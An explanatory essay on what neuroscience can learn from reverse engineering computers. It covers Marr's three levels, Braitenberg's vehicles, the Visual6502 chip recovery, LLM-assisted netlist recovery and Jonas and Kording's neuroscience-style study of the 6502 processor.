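# Reverse engineering the brain and forward engineering computers: what neuroscience can and cannot learn from engineered systems

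## How does building a computer differ from working out how a brain works?

Forward engineering means building a system from a stated purpose down to its parts, so the builder knows what each part is for. Reverse engineering, also called backward engineering, starts from a finished system and works out how it operates and what its parts do. Both terms come from industry. *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, from the IEEE Technical Council on Software Engineering, reproduces definitions for software that a committee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published in 1990. Under these definitions, forward engineering moves from abstract designs to a physical implementation. The first goal of reverse engineering is to identify a system's components and their relationships, and the second is to describe the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. A complete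 parts list meets the first goal but may not meet the second.

Neuroscientists have borrowed the phrase "reverse engineering" for their own work. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith says the investigator should analyze the brain and then use the findings to build a similar product, usually a software simulation. Brette points out in *What is computational neuroscience?* that nobody would describe astronomy as reverse engineering the planets. The phrase implies that the thing under study has a function and a plan that serves it. Scientists dispute whether a brain has anything like a plan, but hardly anyone doubts that it does useful work for the animal.

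A computer is a good comparison because it is a complicated information processor that people already understand. Researchers can check a method's answer against ground truth, which is independent knowledge of how the system works. For a processor, this knowledge exists at every scale.

### From an instruction down to a transistor

A processor carries out a program one instruction at a time. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe this cycle for the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that they then studied as though it were a brain. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into electrical signals. These signals switch on the parts the instruction needs, including the registers, which hold one number each, and the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which does the arithmetic. The result goes to a register or back to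 memory, and the cycle starts again.

In RISC-V, a current standard for processor instructions, the designers have written down exactly what it means to add two numbers. RISC-V's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* defines ADD as an operation that takes the numbers in two registers, each 32 bits wide, and writes the lowest 32 bits of their sum to a third. If the sum is too big to fit, the processor ignores the excess. The designers explain that a program can usually check for overflow with little extra work by using other instructions. The instruction that does nothing is an addition of zero to zero, which they chose because it was likely to take the fewest resources on a wide range of chips. An experimenter who recorded from the adder of a very simple RISC-V chip could therefore find it active during an instruction meant to do nothing, and could not learn the reason from the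 recording.

The ALU is one level down. The textbook chapter *Boolean Arithmetic*, from the Nand2Tetris course, describes the design of a small one. The designers first listed the eighteen operations they wanted, then worked back to six control bits, each of which controls one simple step. Two bits control whether the first input is set to zero and whether its bits are flipped, and two do the same for the second input. One bit chooses between adding and a logical AND, and the last controls whether the output's bits are flipped. To compute *x* − 1, the ALU sets the second input to zero, flips its bits to all ones, which represents −1, and adds. It has no separate component for subtracting one. It also has no multiplier, because the designers left multiplication to software to keep the hardware cheap.

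The row of ones stands for −1 only by convention. In a system of *n* bits, engineers write −*x* as the binary code for 2ⁿ − *x*. With four bits, −2 becomes 1110 and −3 becomes 1101. Adding them and dropping the fifth bit gives 1011, the code for −5. But 1110 and 1101 are also the ordinary binary codes for 14 and 13. If a program uses them that way, the same addition gives 11 instead of 27, because the dropped bit was worth 16. The adder's activity is identical in the two cases. The meaning of the bits depends on how the rest of the program uses them, and the designer knows that meaning because the designer chose the code.

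The adder is a row of one-bit adders. Each takes a bit *a* from one number, a bit *b* from the other, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It outputs a sum bit and a new carry, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 2 × new carry + sum bit.

| Ones among the inputs | Possible values of *abc* | carry | sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 100, 010 or 001 | 0 | 1 |
| two | 110, 101 or 011 | 1 | 0 |
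| three | 111 | 1 | 1 |

A circuit can add 9 and 5, or 1001 and 0101 in binary, using a one-bit adder for each column. The rightmost adder receives two ones and outputs 0 with a carry of 1. The next receives two zeros and that carry, and outputs 1. The remaining two adders each output 1, so the answer is 1110, or 14. Before drawing any circuit, the designer writes a truth table, which lists the correct outputs for every combination of inputs. A one-bit adder has only eight such combinations, so anyone can test a finished one completely.

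A designer can implement the table in hardware with logic gates, small circuits that each compute a true-or-false function. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the carry bit is 1 when at least two are. Two simpler adders and one extra gate can produce both bits, as can nine NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

The lowest-level components of a computer are transistors. Each has three terminals and works as a switch, with the voltage at one terminal controlling whether current can flow between the other two. To make a NAND gate, an engineer can put two switches in series between the output wire and ground and let a weak supply hold the wire at a high voltage. The voltage falls only when both switches are on. The 6502 has 3,510 of these switching transistors, and Jonas and Kording stress that they are all of one type and behave deterministically.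 The designer also knows that the exact voltage on the wire does not matter as long as the next gate reads it as the right bit.

Engineers include each part of a computer to build something at the next level up. They use transistors to make logic gates, gates to make the circuit that handles carries, and that circuit to make a machine that adds.

### What a neuroscientist has instead

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends signals of its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory connection) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin typically act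 more slowly and on many cells at once. They change how readily neurons respond and how strong their synapses are, so the same wiring can behave differently from one minute to the next. A neural circuit is a group of connected neurons that together do a job, such as turning the eyes towards a sound.

The brain differs greatly in scale from the 6502. Eliasmith puts the human brain at about a hundred billion neurons, with tens or hundreds of kinds of neurotransmitter. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, estimates that a brain has some ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as gates. The brain's parts are also less reliable. According to Eliasmith, synapses fail much of the time, and both the amount of transmitter in each packet and the time a spike takes to travel down an axon vary.

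Size and noise make the brain slow to study, but a different difficulty is that neuroscientists lack the other knowledge a computer's designer has. They have no manual defining the brain's operations, no list of intended operations, and no module borders drawn by a designer. They cannot write a complete truth table for even a single neuron. With ten thousand inputs, each simply on or off, the table would have to cover 2^10,000 cases, a number more than three thousand digits long, and it would still leave out the timing of the inputs, the neuromodulators and the cell's own history. Learning also changes the wiring. Neuroscientists do not know in advance what to ignore, which *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues, 2009) counts among the main differences from reverse engineering man-made apparatus. Some neuroscientists take the single neuron,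 the synapse or even one membrane protein as the level that matters, and others take large populations of cells.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who worked on vision in both brains and machines, argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three kinds of explanation. His example was the adding done by a supermarket cash register.

The top level, the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The cash register adds, and Marr derives the reason from what shoppers would accept. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles. Buying an item and returning it should leave the total at zero. Strictly, these conditions do not define addition, although Marr calls it a theorem that they do. A register that took the cube root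 of the sum of the cubed prices would satisfy all four and would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. For prices in whole cents, addition becomes the only possibility if a one-cent item must always raise the bill by one cent. The slip does not harm Marr's argument, but it shows the risk of inferring a brain's task from a few sensible requirements, because quite different computations may meet them.

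The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register might hold its numbers in decimal or binary digits, and it might work from right to left, passing on a carry, as the row of one-bit adders does. In that design the last column may have to wait for a carry to travel the whole length of the row, so engineers often use circuits with a different algorithm, which gives the same answers but works out the carries in advance.

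The bottom level is the physical implementation. A modern cash register adds with transistors, an old one with gears, and a child following the same right-to-left rule with pencil marks. Marr illustrates how much the hardware can vary with a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that never loses at noughts and crosses.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected and that the top one was the most neglected. An engineer starts at the top, whereas a physiologist usually starts at the bottom, with electrodes. Marr remarked that someone recording from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to work out what a given element was doing. Marr's best-known comparison is with birds. Studying only feathers will not explain flight, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics.

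Marr had learned this from his own work. In 1969 he published a theory that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million large cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Even assuming the theory was correct, it disappointed him. It implied that a versatile mechanical arm would need a large, simple memory, but did not explain why or what to put in it.

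### Forward problems and inverse problems

An engineer who has a circuit diagram and knows how each part behaves can calculate what the circuit will do. This is a forward problem, and it has one answer, or one distribution of answers if the parts are noisy. Inferring the circuit from what it does is an inverse problem, and many different circuits may fit the same behaviour.

A small invented case shows how this happens. An input neuron fires at *x* spikes per second. It drives an output neuron directly with strength *d*. It also drives a middle neuron with strength *g*, which in turn acts on the output with strength *m*. If everything simply adds up, the output fires at (*d* + *gm*)*x*. Here are three such circuits:

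| Circuit | d | g | m | Output at x = 5 | Output at x = 10 | Output at x = 10, middle neuron silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

In A the middle neuron carries the whole signal, while in B it reduces the output. The circuits are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, so an experimenter who only varies the input and measures the output cannot tell them apart. More trials would show more precisely that the sum *d* + *gm* is 6, but they would not determine *d* or *gm* separately.

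Silencing the middle neuron reveals *d* and separates B from the other two. Recording from the middle neuron reveals *g*, since it fires at 20 spikes per second in A and 30 in C when *x* is 10. Once *d* and *g* are known, the experimenter can calculate *m*. Statisticians use the term identifiability for whether the available data single out one explanation or leave several that fit equally well. Identifiability depends on the assumptions as well as the data. Here the experimenter had to know that there was only one middle neuron, because a second, hidden one would bring back the ambiguity.

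Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures or parameter values produce the same behaviour, and Marom and colleagues hold that it is widespread in living systems. But the equivalence is often incomplete. The two kinds of adder return the same sums but take different times, so one could tell them apart by timing them. Marr used a similar approach on human vision. With Tomaso Poggio, he devised two algorithms for judging depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. Both rested on the same computational theory, but experiments on what people perceive ruled out the first as the brain's method. Marr observed that algorithms that agree under easy conditions tend to fail in very different ways under hard ones.

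### Braitenberg's vehicles

The contrast between inventing and analysing is the theme of *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), a short book by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It describes imaginary machines of growing complexity, and the early ones need only a few sensors, motors and wires.

Braitenberg's Vehicle 2a is a cart with a light sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and more light means more speed. If a lamp to the left makes the left sensor read 8 and the right one 4, the left wheel turns at 8 and the right at 4, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp. In Vehicle 2b the wires are crossed, so the left wheel turns at 4 and the right at 8, and the cart turns towards the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg's mock diagnosis of 2a as a coward and 2b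 as aggressive. In Vehicle 3a the wires run straight again, but light slows the motors. This cart turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, which Braitenberg calls love. *Let's Build a Brain* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) animates the same wirings as small swimming creatures with two eyes and two flippers, and viewers can watch the apparent motive change when the two connections cross over or switch from excitatory to inhibitory.

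*Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page that introduces a simulator for these machines, describes what Braitenberg called the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which is that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces that behaviour. Vehicles 2b and 3a show why. Suppose that each wheel of Vehicle 3a turns at 10 minus the reading of its sensor. With the lamp to the left, the wheels turn at 2 and 6. The difference is 4, the same as in Vehicle 2b, and the two vehicles' differences match for any pair of readings up to 10. The carts therefore steer identically whenever they receive the same sensor readings, although 2b has crossed excitatory wires and 3a has straight inhibitory ones. An observer who logged only the rate of turning could not tell them apart, but one who also logged speed could, because 2b speeds up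 as it approaches the lamp and 3a slows down.

Shalizi's review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, draws a hopeful conclusion from the law. If inventing a mechanism is so much easier than decoding one, nature's mechanisms may be less complicated than they look from outside. That may be right, but the law applies less widely than its name suggests. Braitenberg's inventor can wire up anything and enjoy whatever it does, while an engineer has to build something that performs a set task. That can be very hard, as Marr's account of early computer vision shows. Almost nobody in the 1960s expected it to be difficult to get a machine to find the edges of objects in a picture, but it was. The law holds best when the builder and the observer are dealing with the same mechanism.

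Marom and colleagues set up such a case with a real vehicle. They connected a Lego robot with two ultrasonic "eyes" to a dish of living cortical neurons. A computer program used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired after each stimulus to decide which eye had detected the nearer object, and steered the robot accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles throughout a run of 1,500 seconds. The team then analysed the culture as a physiologist with a wrong hypothesis might, assuming that it signalled through its overall firing rate, regardless of which neuron fired. They divided a tenth of a second of activity after each stimulus into five-millisecond slices, counted all the spikes in each slice, and trained a statistical classifier on the counts. The classifier identified the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time on data not used in training. By the field's usual standards, that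 would be good evidence for a rate code, but the team knew that the robot was not steered by one because they had written the steering program.

The spike counts did contain the information, but the robot didn't use it. An intervention might have exposed the error. If someone had fed the steering program patterns with the same total counts but a shuffled order of neurons, the robot should have started hitting things. The team also had ground truth only for how the program read the spikes, not for how the living culture produced them. Even so, the physiologist in this exercise had a fixed environment, a trivial task and nearly unlimited access to the relevant data, and got a well-supported wrong answer.

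It seems that more measurement could give neuroscientists some of what an engineer knows about a computer, such as its wiring, how each part responds and what happens when a part is removed. The engineer also knows what the system is for, which level of description matters and which differences count as noise, and it is not obvious that these can be measured in a brain. Neuroscience therefore has to ask which of the engineer's advantages enough data could replace.

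## How do engineers recover the design of a machine they did not build?

Like neuroscientists, hardware reverse engineers start with a finished object whose plans they do not have. They examine chips to find counterfeits, security flaws and secretly added circuits. They first recover the chip's netlist, a list of its components and the connections between them, and then try to work out what the circuit does. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that most research on interpreting netlists stops at identifying modules such as registers and adders. Few researchers have tried to recover the whole algorithm or explain what it is for.

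### From a chip to a netlist

The original paper designs of the 6502 chip were long gone by 2009, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, a blog post on the chip's history. That summer Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman began recovering the circuit from surviving chips in a project called Visual6502. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) presented the results at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference.

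The team removed the chip's casing with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope in 72 shots, and joined these into one 342-megapixel image. A chip is a stack of layers, so a picture of the surface was not enough. The bottom layer is silicon that conducts in some areas. Wires of polysilicon, another form of silicon, run above it, and metal wires run above those. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Photos of MOS 6502D*, the team stripped off both layers of wire, photographed the silicon underneath, and aligned that picture with the first.

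According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, James then traced the shapes on every layer by hand, in his spare time, between 11 November and 12 December 2009. The team had spent about two months trying to automate the tracing, but gave up because cleaning up dirt, damage and falsely detected features took longer than drawing the shapes. Jonas and Kording instead credit computer vision algorithms with this step.

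Once the shapes were complete, a program could find the netlist just by working out which shapes overlapped. A polysilicon wire forms a transistor where it crosses a conducting strip of silicon, and switches that transistor on and off. Shapes that touch or are joined by a contact form a single wire.

The simulated chip started up properly on 26 December, and the team kept checking it until May 2010. They also recovered the design of the chip that produced the picture in Atari's game console and connected the two chips in simulation. A program supplied the contents of the game's memory and switched the clock signal on and off, and the simulated wiring determined everything else. The team obtained pictures from *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* by reading the colour and brightness at each tick of the clock, without needing to know anything about the processor's instructions.

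The Visual6502 team needed to know about transistors. Their simulator treats each one as a perfect switch that acts instantly and replaces some of the electrical behaviour with rules of thumb. For example, when two regions with no power supply become connected, the simulator gives both the voltage of the region with more components. The team calls this rule "completely non-physical", but it works because the exact voltages do not matter.

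The team had produced a complete parts list and a working copy of the 6502 without having to describe the chip at a higher level, so the copy did not explain how the chip works. According to Visual6502, many people understand the 6502's instructions, but almost nobody apart from the original designers understands how the physical chip carries them out.

Newer chips are much harder to copy in this way because they can contain billions of transistors, which analysts need electron microscopes to see. Karadağ and colleagues found that most published work deals with manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010, and that none covers the type of transistor introduced around 2022. Errors also build up from one step to the next, so people still have to correct the results by hand.

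### From transistors to gates and modules

To move up a level, an analyst groups transistors into gates. In the 6502, a gate's output is low only when some path of switched-on transistors connects it to ground, so the analyst can work out the gate's function by listing the paths. Suppose one path runs through transistors *a* and *b* in series, and another through *c* alone. The output is low when *a* and *b* are both on, or when *c* is on, so the gate computes NOT((*a* AND *b*) OR *c*). Makers of larger chips reuse the same gate layouts thousands of times, and analysts often find the gates by matching images of the chip against a library of known layouts.

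Grouping gates into modules is harder. Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) observe in *I see an IC* that people grasp a single gate easily but soon struggle with the functions that several gates compute together. The software that turns a design into gates also discards much of what an analyst would like to know. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) list the losses, including the borders between modules, which wires carry the bits of one number, and the order of those bits. The software may also merge logic from neighbouring modules or duplicate whole sub-circuits.

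Analysts recover some of the design by looking for patterns that engineers tend to produce. The bits of one register usually share a control signal. A chain of carries suggests arithmetic. In an adder, the lowest input bits can affect many output bits and the highest only a few, which reveals the order of the bits. If a group of memory cells feeds back into its own inputs, it may be storing which step the machine has reached. An analyst who suspects that a block is an adder can use a program to prove that it adds correctly for every input.

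Klix and colleagues tried all this on a chip from the iPhone 7 that Apple's engineers call Maggie. It is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit depends on a configuration file that it loads at startup. The team found the file in the phone's publicly available firmware and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates. They already knew from leaked schematics, the firmware and Apple's patents that Maggie controls the motor that imitates the click of a home button. The automatic methods still failed on the control logic. Some of these methods look for small groups of gates that feed back on one another, but one such group in Maggie contained more than 5,000 gates, so the team worked through the control logic by hand. Their netlist also had 36 connections with a missing end, which they could repair only after they understood the surrounding circuit.

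Hardware reverse engineers seldom try to understand a whole chip. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) gave eight trained students and one expert a netlist of 4,653 components and asked them to remove a hidden watermark, a circuit that identifies the design's owner. Only 54 of the components were related to the watermark. Becker and colleagues propose that analysts given such a task look for candidate components, check them, and act on the ones that pass. The participants had a great advantage because they had the research paper describing the watermarking scheme, so they knew what to look for.

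Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) automated much more of the process in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*. They removed all the names from a netlist and asked language models to rewrite it as code like a hardware designer's, in which "counter + 1" might replace a long chain of gates. They first grouped the one-bit memory cells that seemed to belong together. For each group, they gave a separate model all the logic that determines the group's next value. A checking program then either proved the rewritten code equivalent to the gates or returned an input on which the two differed.

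A plain copy of the gates would also pass that check, so Efe and colleagues counted a recovery only if it also removed more than 60 per cent of the basic logical operators. Their method succeeded in 17 of 21 pairings of a model with a circuit, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386 processor.

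Efe and colleagues also divided the netlists of two test circuits with standard algorithms that look for densely connected clusters or cut as few connections as possible. None of these divisions led to a successful recovery, even when the models received pieces of similar size and the checker tested every piece. Recovery seems to require pieces that follow functional boundaries, and the density of connections was a poor guide to those boundaries in these circuits.

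Efe and colleagues also measured how much a better description helps. They asked one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 19 questions about the behaviour of a small circuit, using 42 provably equivalent descriptions. Haiku answered 44 per cent correctly with descriptions close to the original gates, and 82 to 87 per cent correctly with descriptions that had at least 40 per cent fewer operators than the original. The test covered only one model and one circuit, but it shows how much descriptions of the same behaviour can differ in usefulness.

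### What makes this possible

Hardware analysts rely on several advantages:

- The parts are standard and their behaviour is known. An analyst who has understood one copy of a gate has understood all the others.
- Designers divide their work into modules, even if the software later blurs the borders.
- Engineers everywhere learn the same principles of design, so an adder on an unfamiliar chip probably resembles adders the analyst has seen before.
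- Patents, manuals and leaked schematics often show what a chip is for.
- There are spare copies. Analysts often cut one chip in half to measure its layers before they start stripping another. Karadağ and colleagues note that a perfect result takes several samples, because a mistake in preparation can ruin one.
- Analysts can usually choose the inputs. To decode the configuration files of an FPGA, researchers build a design, change a single element and see which bits of the file change with it.

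Not all of these are necessary. Efe and colleagues' models had no documents and no working chip to experiment on, but they had an error-free netlist and the function of every gate. Neuroscientists have less reliable wiring diagrams and know less about what each component does. They can use other animals of the same species as spare copies, although no two brains have identical wiring.

### Learning from inputs and outputs alone

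An analyst who cannot open a machine can still feed it inputs and watch what comes out. How much this reveals depends on what the analyst already knows. For example, a combination lock might open only when the right *n* digits are entered in order, with the analyst resetting it before each attempt. Every wrong code produces the same result, so a failed attempt rules out only that code. Finding the right one can take up to 10ⁿ trials, and takes about half that on average. At one trial a second, a four-digit lock takes less than three hours at worst, while a ten-digit lock could take 317 years.

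Now suppose that the lock clicks after each correct digit. The experimenter needs at most ten trials for each position, or 100 trials for the ten-digit lock. For a lock with *n* digits, observing this one internal event reduces the maximum from 10ⁿ trials to 10*n*.

The mathematician Edward Moore studied the general problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from its present state to a next one, and in Moore's version the output depends only on the state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows only that it is of this kind. However long the experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs and behaved differently afterwards. For example, a locked box that has stayed shut for every code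 of up to six digits may still open with a seven-digit code.

Experimenters can do better if they know a limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most *n* states each behave differently, some sequence of no more than 2*n* − 1 inputs will expose the difference. An experimenter who knows the limit and can reset the machine can therefore determine its behaviour by trying every sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs. Moore also showed that one long experiment without resets can be enough, provided that the experimenter knows the number of states, every state can be reached from every other, and no two states behave alike.

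These experiments are finite but can be enormous. A four-digit lock has six states: one for each number of correct digits from zero to four, and one for a mistake. An experimenter who knew only that the box had ten buttons and at most six states would have to consider all 100 billion sequences of eleven digits, while someone who knew it was a four-digit lock would have to try only 10,000 codes.

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) describes a much faster algorithm, but it needs more help. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular sequence of inputs. It can also propose a complete model of the machine, and a teacher must then either confirm the model or supply a sequence on which the model and the machine differ.

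The learner records its results in a table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that brings the machine to some state, each column stands for a possible continuation, and each entry shows whether the machine accepts the sequence followed by the continuation. If two rows have the same entries, the learner provisionally treats them as the same state. If adding one more input to a row's sequence produces a pattern of entries that matches no existing state, the learner adds a new state. If two matching rows no longer match after the same input is added to both, it adds a column that separates them. When the table needs no more changes, the learner proposes the machine that the table describes. Each counterexample to a proposal leads to at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* proposals. For a fixed set of inputs, the number of tests grows only as a polynomial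 in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample.

With a combination lock, the learner might first propose a lock that never opens, and the teacher would have to reply with the code. Angluin's algorithm avoids the long search because the teacher already knows the answer, but nobody studying an unfamiliar machine has such a teacher. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher, with the weaker guarantee that the model will probably agree with the machine on most inputs of the kind tested. A model of the lock that always predicts "closed" could meet that guarantee.

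Moore and Angluin assumed a machine that responds the same way each time and does not change its rules. An animal may tire or learn during the experiment, and the experimenter usually cannot reset it. Even in the ideal case, the method recovers only a machine's behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between machines that behave identically.

Access to a circuit's wiring can make it easier to work out which inputs unlock it. Efe and colleagues locked three small circuits so that each stayed in reset until it received the right sequence of four or eight inputs. Using only the netlist, which lists a circuit's components and their connections, the language model Haiku found a working sequence in 52 of 60 replies. A random guess would have succeeded at most once in 14 attempts on one version and once in 254 on the others.

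### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij compare two historical attempts at reverse engineering, one of a material and one of a computer. They argue that success meant something quite different in each, and that neuroscientists confuse the two meanings.

Chinese potters had been making porcelain for centuries when large quantities began to reach Europe in the sixteenth century. European governments sent spies to learn the method, and entrepreneurs experimented with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Makers in Florence produced a soft version around 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A Jesuit missionary, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, described the Chinese method in letters of 1712 and 1722. Guest and colleagues consider industrial espionage a necessary part of the search, but these letters came too late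 to help Böttger.

Someone trying to copy porcelain could check the result by comparing properties such as whiteness and how much light it let through with those of the original. Guest and colleagues call the copy structurally equivalent to the original if it has all the original's relevant properties. Each additional matching property makes it more likely that the two are the same material.

In 1967 the Soviet Union invited six other Eastern bloc countries to help build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes announced in 1964 that could all run the same software. The first of the compatible machines, called the ES EVM series, was in production by 1971. The engineers used spying, legally obtained licences and their own knowledge of computer design. They also knew the System/360's instructions and its code for representing characters, so they could build to a specification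 instead of guessing it from the machine's behaviour.

The copies ran IBM's software, but their internal designs could be quite different from IBM's. The ES-1040, for example, used several techniques for running faster that IBM had never combined in one System/360 machine. The American company RCA had taken a similar approach with its Spectra 70 computers, which it advertised as having the same ordinary instructions as IBM's machines but different internal logic.

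Guest and colleagues call two computers functionally equivalent if every program that runs on the original also runs on the copy and gives the same output for every input. Matching properties are irrelevant to this definition. Two identical laptops can show different images, and a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, can play the same video on very different hardware.

Guest and colleagues accuse neuroscientists of switching between these standards. Researchers describe the brain as a computer, which implies that many different mechanisms could do the same job, but then support a model by showing that its activity correlates with brain recordings or that its parts resemble neurons. One example they give is a 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues, who recommend artificial neural networks partly because the networks perform perceptual tasks well and partly because they predict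 the responses of neurons. Guest and colleagues hold that anyone who regards the mind as a computer should treat structural similarity as irrelevant. They also reject reverse engineering altogether as a method for studying brains, because nobody designed the brain and there are no plans to recover.

### When structural similarity counts as evidence

Guest and colleagues are right that machines can be functionally equivalent without matching structurally, as the ES EVM machines prove. But this does not make structure irrelevant to what a machine computes. The Visual6502 team copied a chip's connections without knowing its instructions, and the copy ran the chip's software. If a copy has the same parts in the same arrangement, and the parts behave the same way, it must compute the same thing. A complete structural match is therefore very strong evidence of functional equivalence, even though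 a mismatch is only weak evidence against it.

Structure can also make equivalence easier to check. Guest and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two computers are functionally equivalent, but that theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of states, so a program given two complete netlists can in principle decide whether they are equivalent, although for large chips this may take impossibly long. Efe and colleagues' two final proofs took a median combined time of two seconds. An engineer comparing the same circuits only by their outputs would not know when to stop, which is the problem Moore described.

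People may also want to know how a machine computes its results, and for that they need structural evidence. In the ES EVM case, for example, the CIA reported in 1980 that the ES-1040's instruction logic did not appear to come from any Western machine. Its analysts could not have learned this from knowing that the ES-1040 ran IBM's software. A neuroscientist can likewise accept that many mechanisms could recognize a face and still ask which one the brain uses. One can consistently call the brain a computer and want a model whose internal workings match the brain's.

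A match is weaker evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predict it too. For example, finding that an unknown adder has two eight-bit inputs does not show whether it passes its carries along or works them out in advance, because both kinds of adder can have such inputs. Finding that each carry depends on the one before it suggests that the adder passes them along. Similarly, a correlation between a model and brain recordings is weak evidence about the mechanism if many different models achieve it. Guest and colleagues' criticism is strongest on this point.

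Inferring a circuit's function from its structure also requires knowing what its parts do. Efe and colleagues tested this by giving the gates in a netlist false labels, so that every AND gate might appear as an OR gate, while keeping the wiring complete and correct. For a circuit of only 43 gates, 379 different assignments of functions to labels survived their first tests, even with inside knowledge of how the defender had prepared the netlist. They hoped the true assignment would give the simplest description. It did among the nine assignments they tried, but the margin was only about as large as the variation between runs.

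## What happened when neuroscience's methods were tried on a microprocessor?

The idea of testing biologists' methods on a machine with a known design goes back to *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a comic essay by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and complained that researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it but seemed to understand it less as the facts piled up. A schoolteacher had once advised him to check a method on a problem whose answer he already knew, so he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

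The biologists buy many working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and look for damage that stops the music. One of them finds a wire that connects the radio to a long, extendable metal object, which is named the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that keeps the music playing without the metal one, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Anyone who knows radios will suspect that the objects are aerials for different wavebands. The removal experiments were sound, but they did not show either camp what an aerial does.

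Lazebnik's test of all this work is whether the biologists can repair the radio. Their catalogue is sometimes enough, for example when one component is black and smells burnt. But the radio may be silent because several adjustable components are out of tune, which does not show in their appearance or connections. A repairman could still fix it, because engineers draw circuits in a standard language that gives each component's value and lets them calculate what the circuit should do. Lazebnik considers the lack of such a language biology's main flaw. He rejects the excuse that cells are too complex for it, because an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

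Lazebnik did not run an experiment, and his radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram. Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording ran a version of his test on the 6502 processor.

### The chip as a laboratory animal

*The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas's short account of the project, explains the problem the project was meant to avoid. Neuroscientists need the right data to tell whether a new method of analysis works, but they need a method they trust to tell whether the data are worth collecting. Testing methods on a processor avoids this problem because its ground truth is available.

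Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on the Visual6502 team's netlist. They chose three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no working controls, so the chip started each game and ran without a player.

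Jonas and Kording set the standard of success in advance. They wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would lead towards the explanation that a student of electrical engineering can give of how a processor's parts work together to carry out an instruction.

### Wiring and lesions

They began with the wiring. In earlier work they had written an algorithm that sorts the cells in a wiring diagram into types by which other cells they connect to and how far away those are, and had run it on the part of the chip that holds three registers. One resulting group contained transistors that hold a bit from one tick of the clock to the next. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

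The groups reflect real differences in the circuit and roughly match the jobs that transistors do. They are not types of transistor, because the 6502 has only one type, and a transistor in an inverter differs from one in a storage cell only in its position. A biologist who took the groups for cell types would therefore have been wrong. The algorithm produces only the groups, and only someone who already knows the chip can say what each one does. Jonas and Kording could not have simulated the chip without a wiring diagram, so they do not dismiss such diagrams. They complain that nobody has a method for using one to work out how the processor works.

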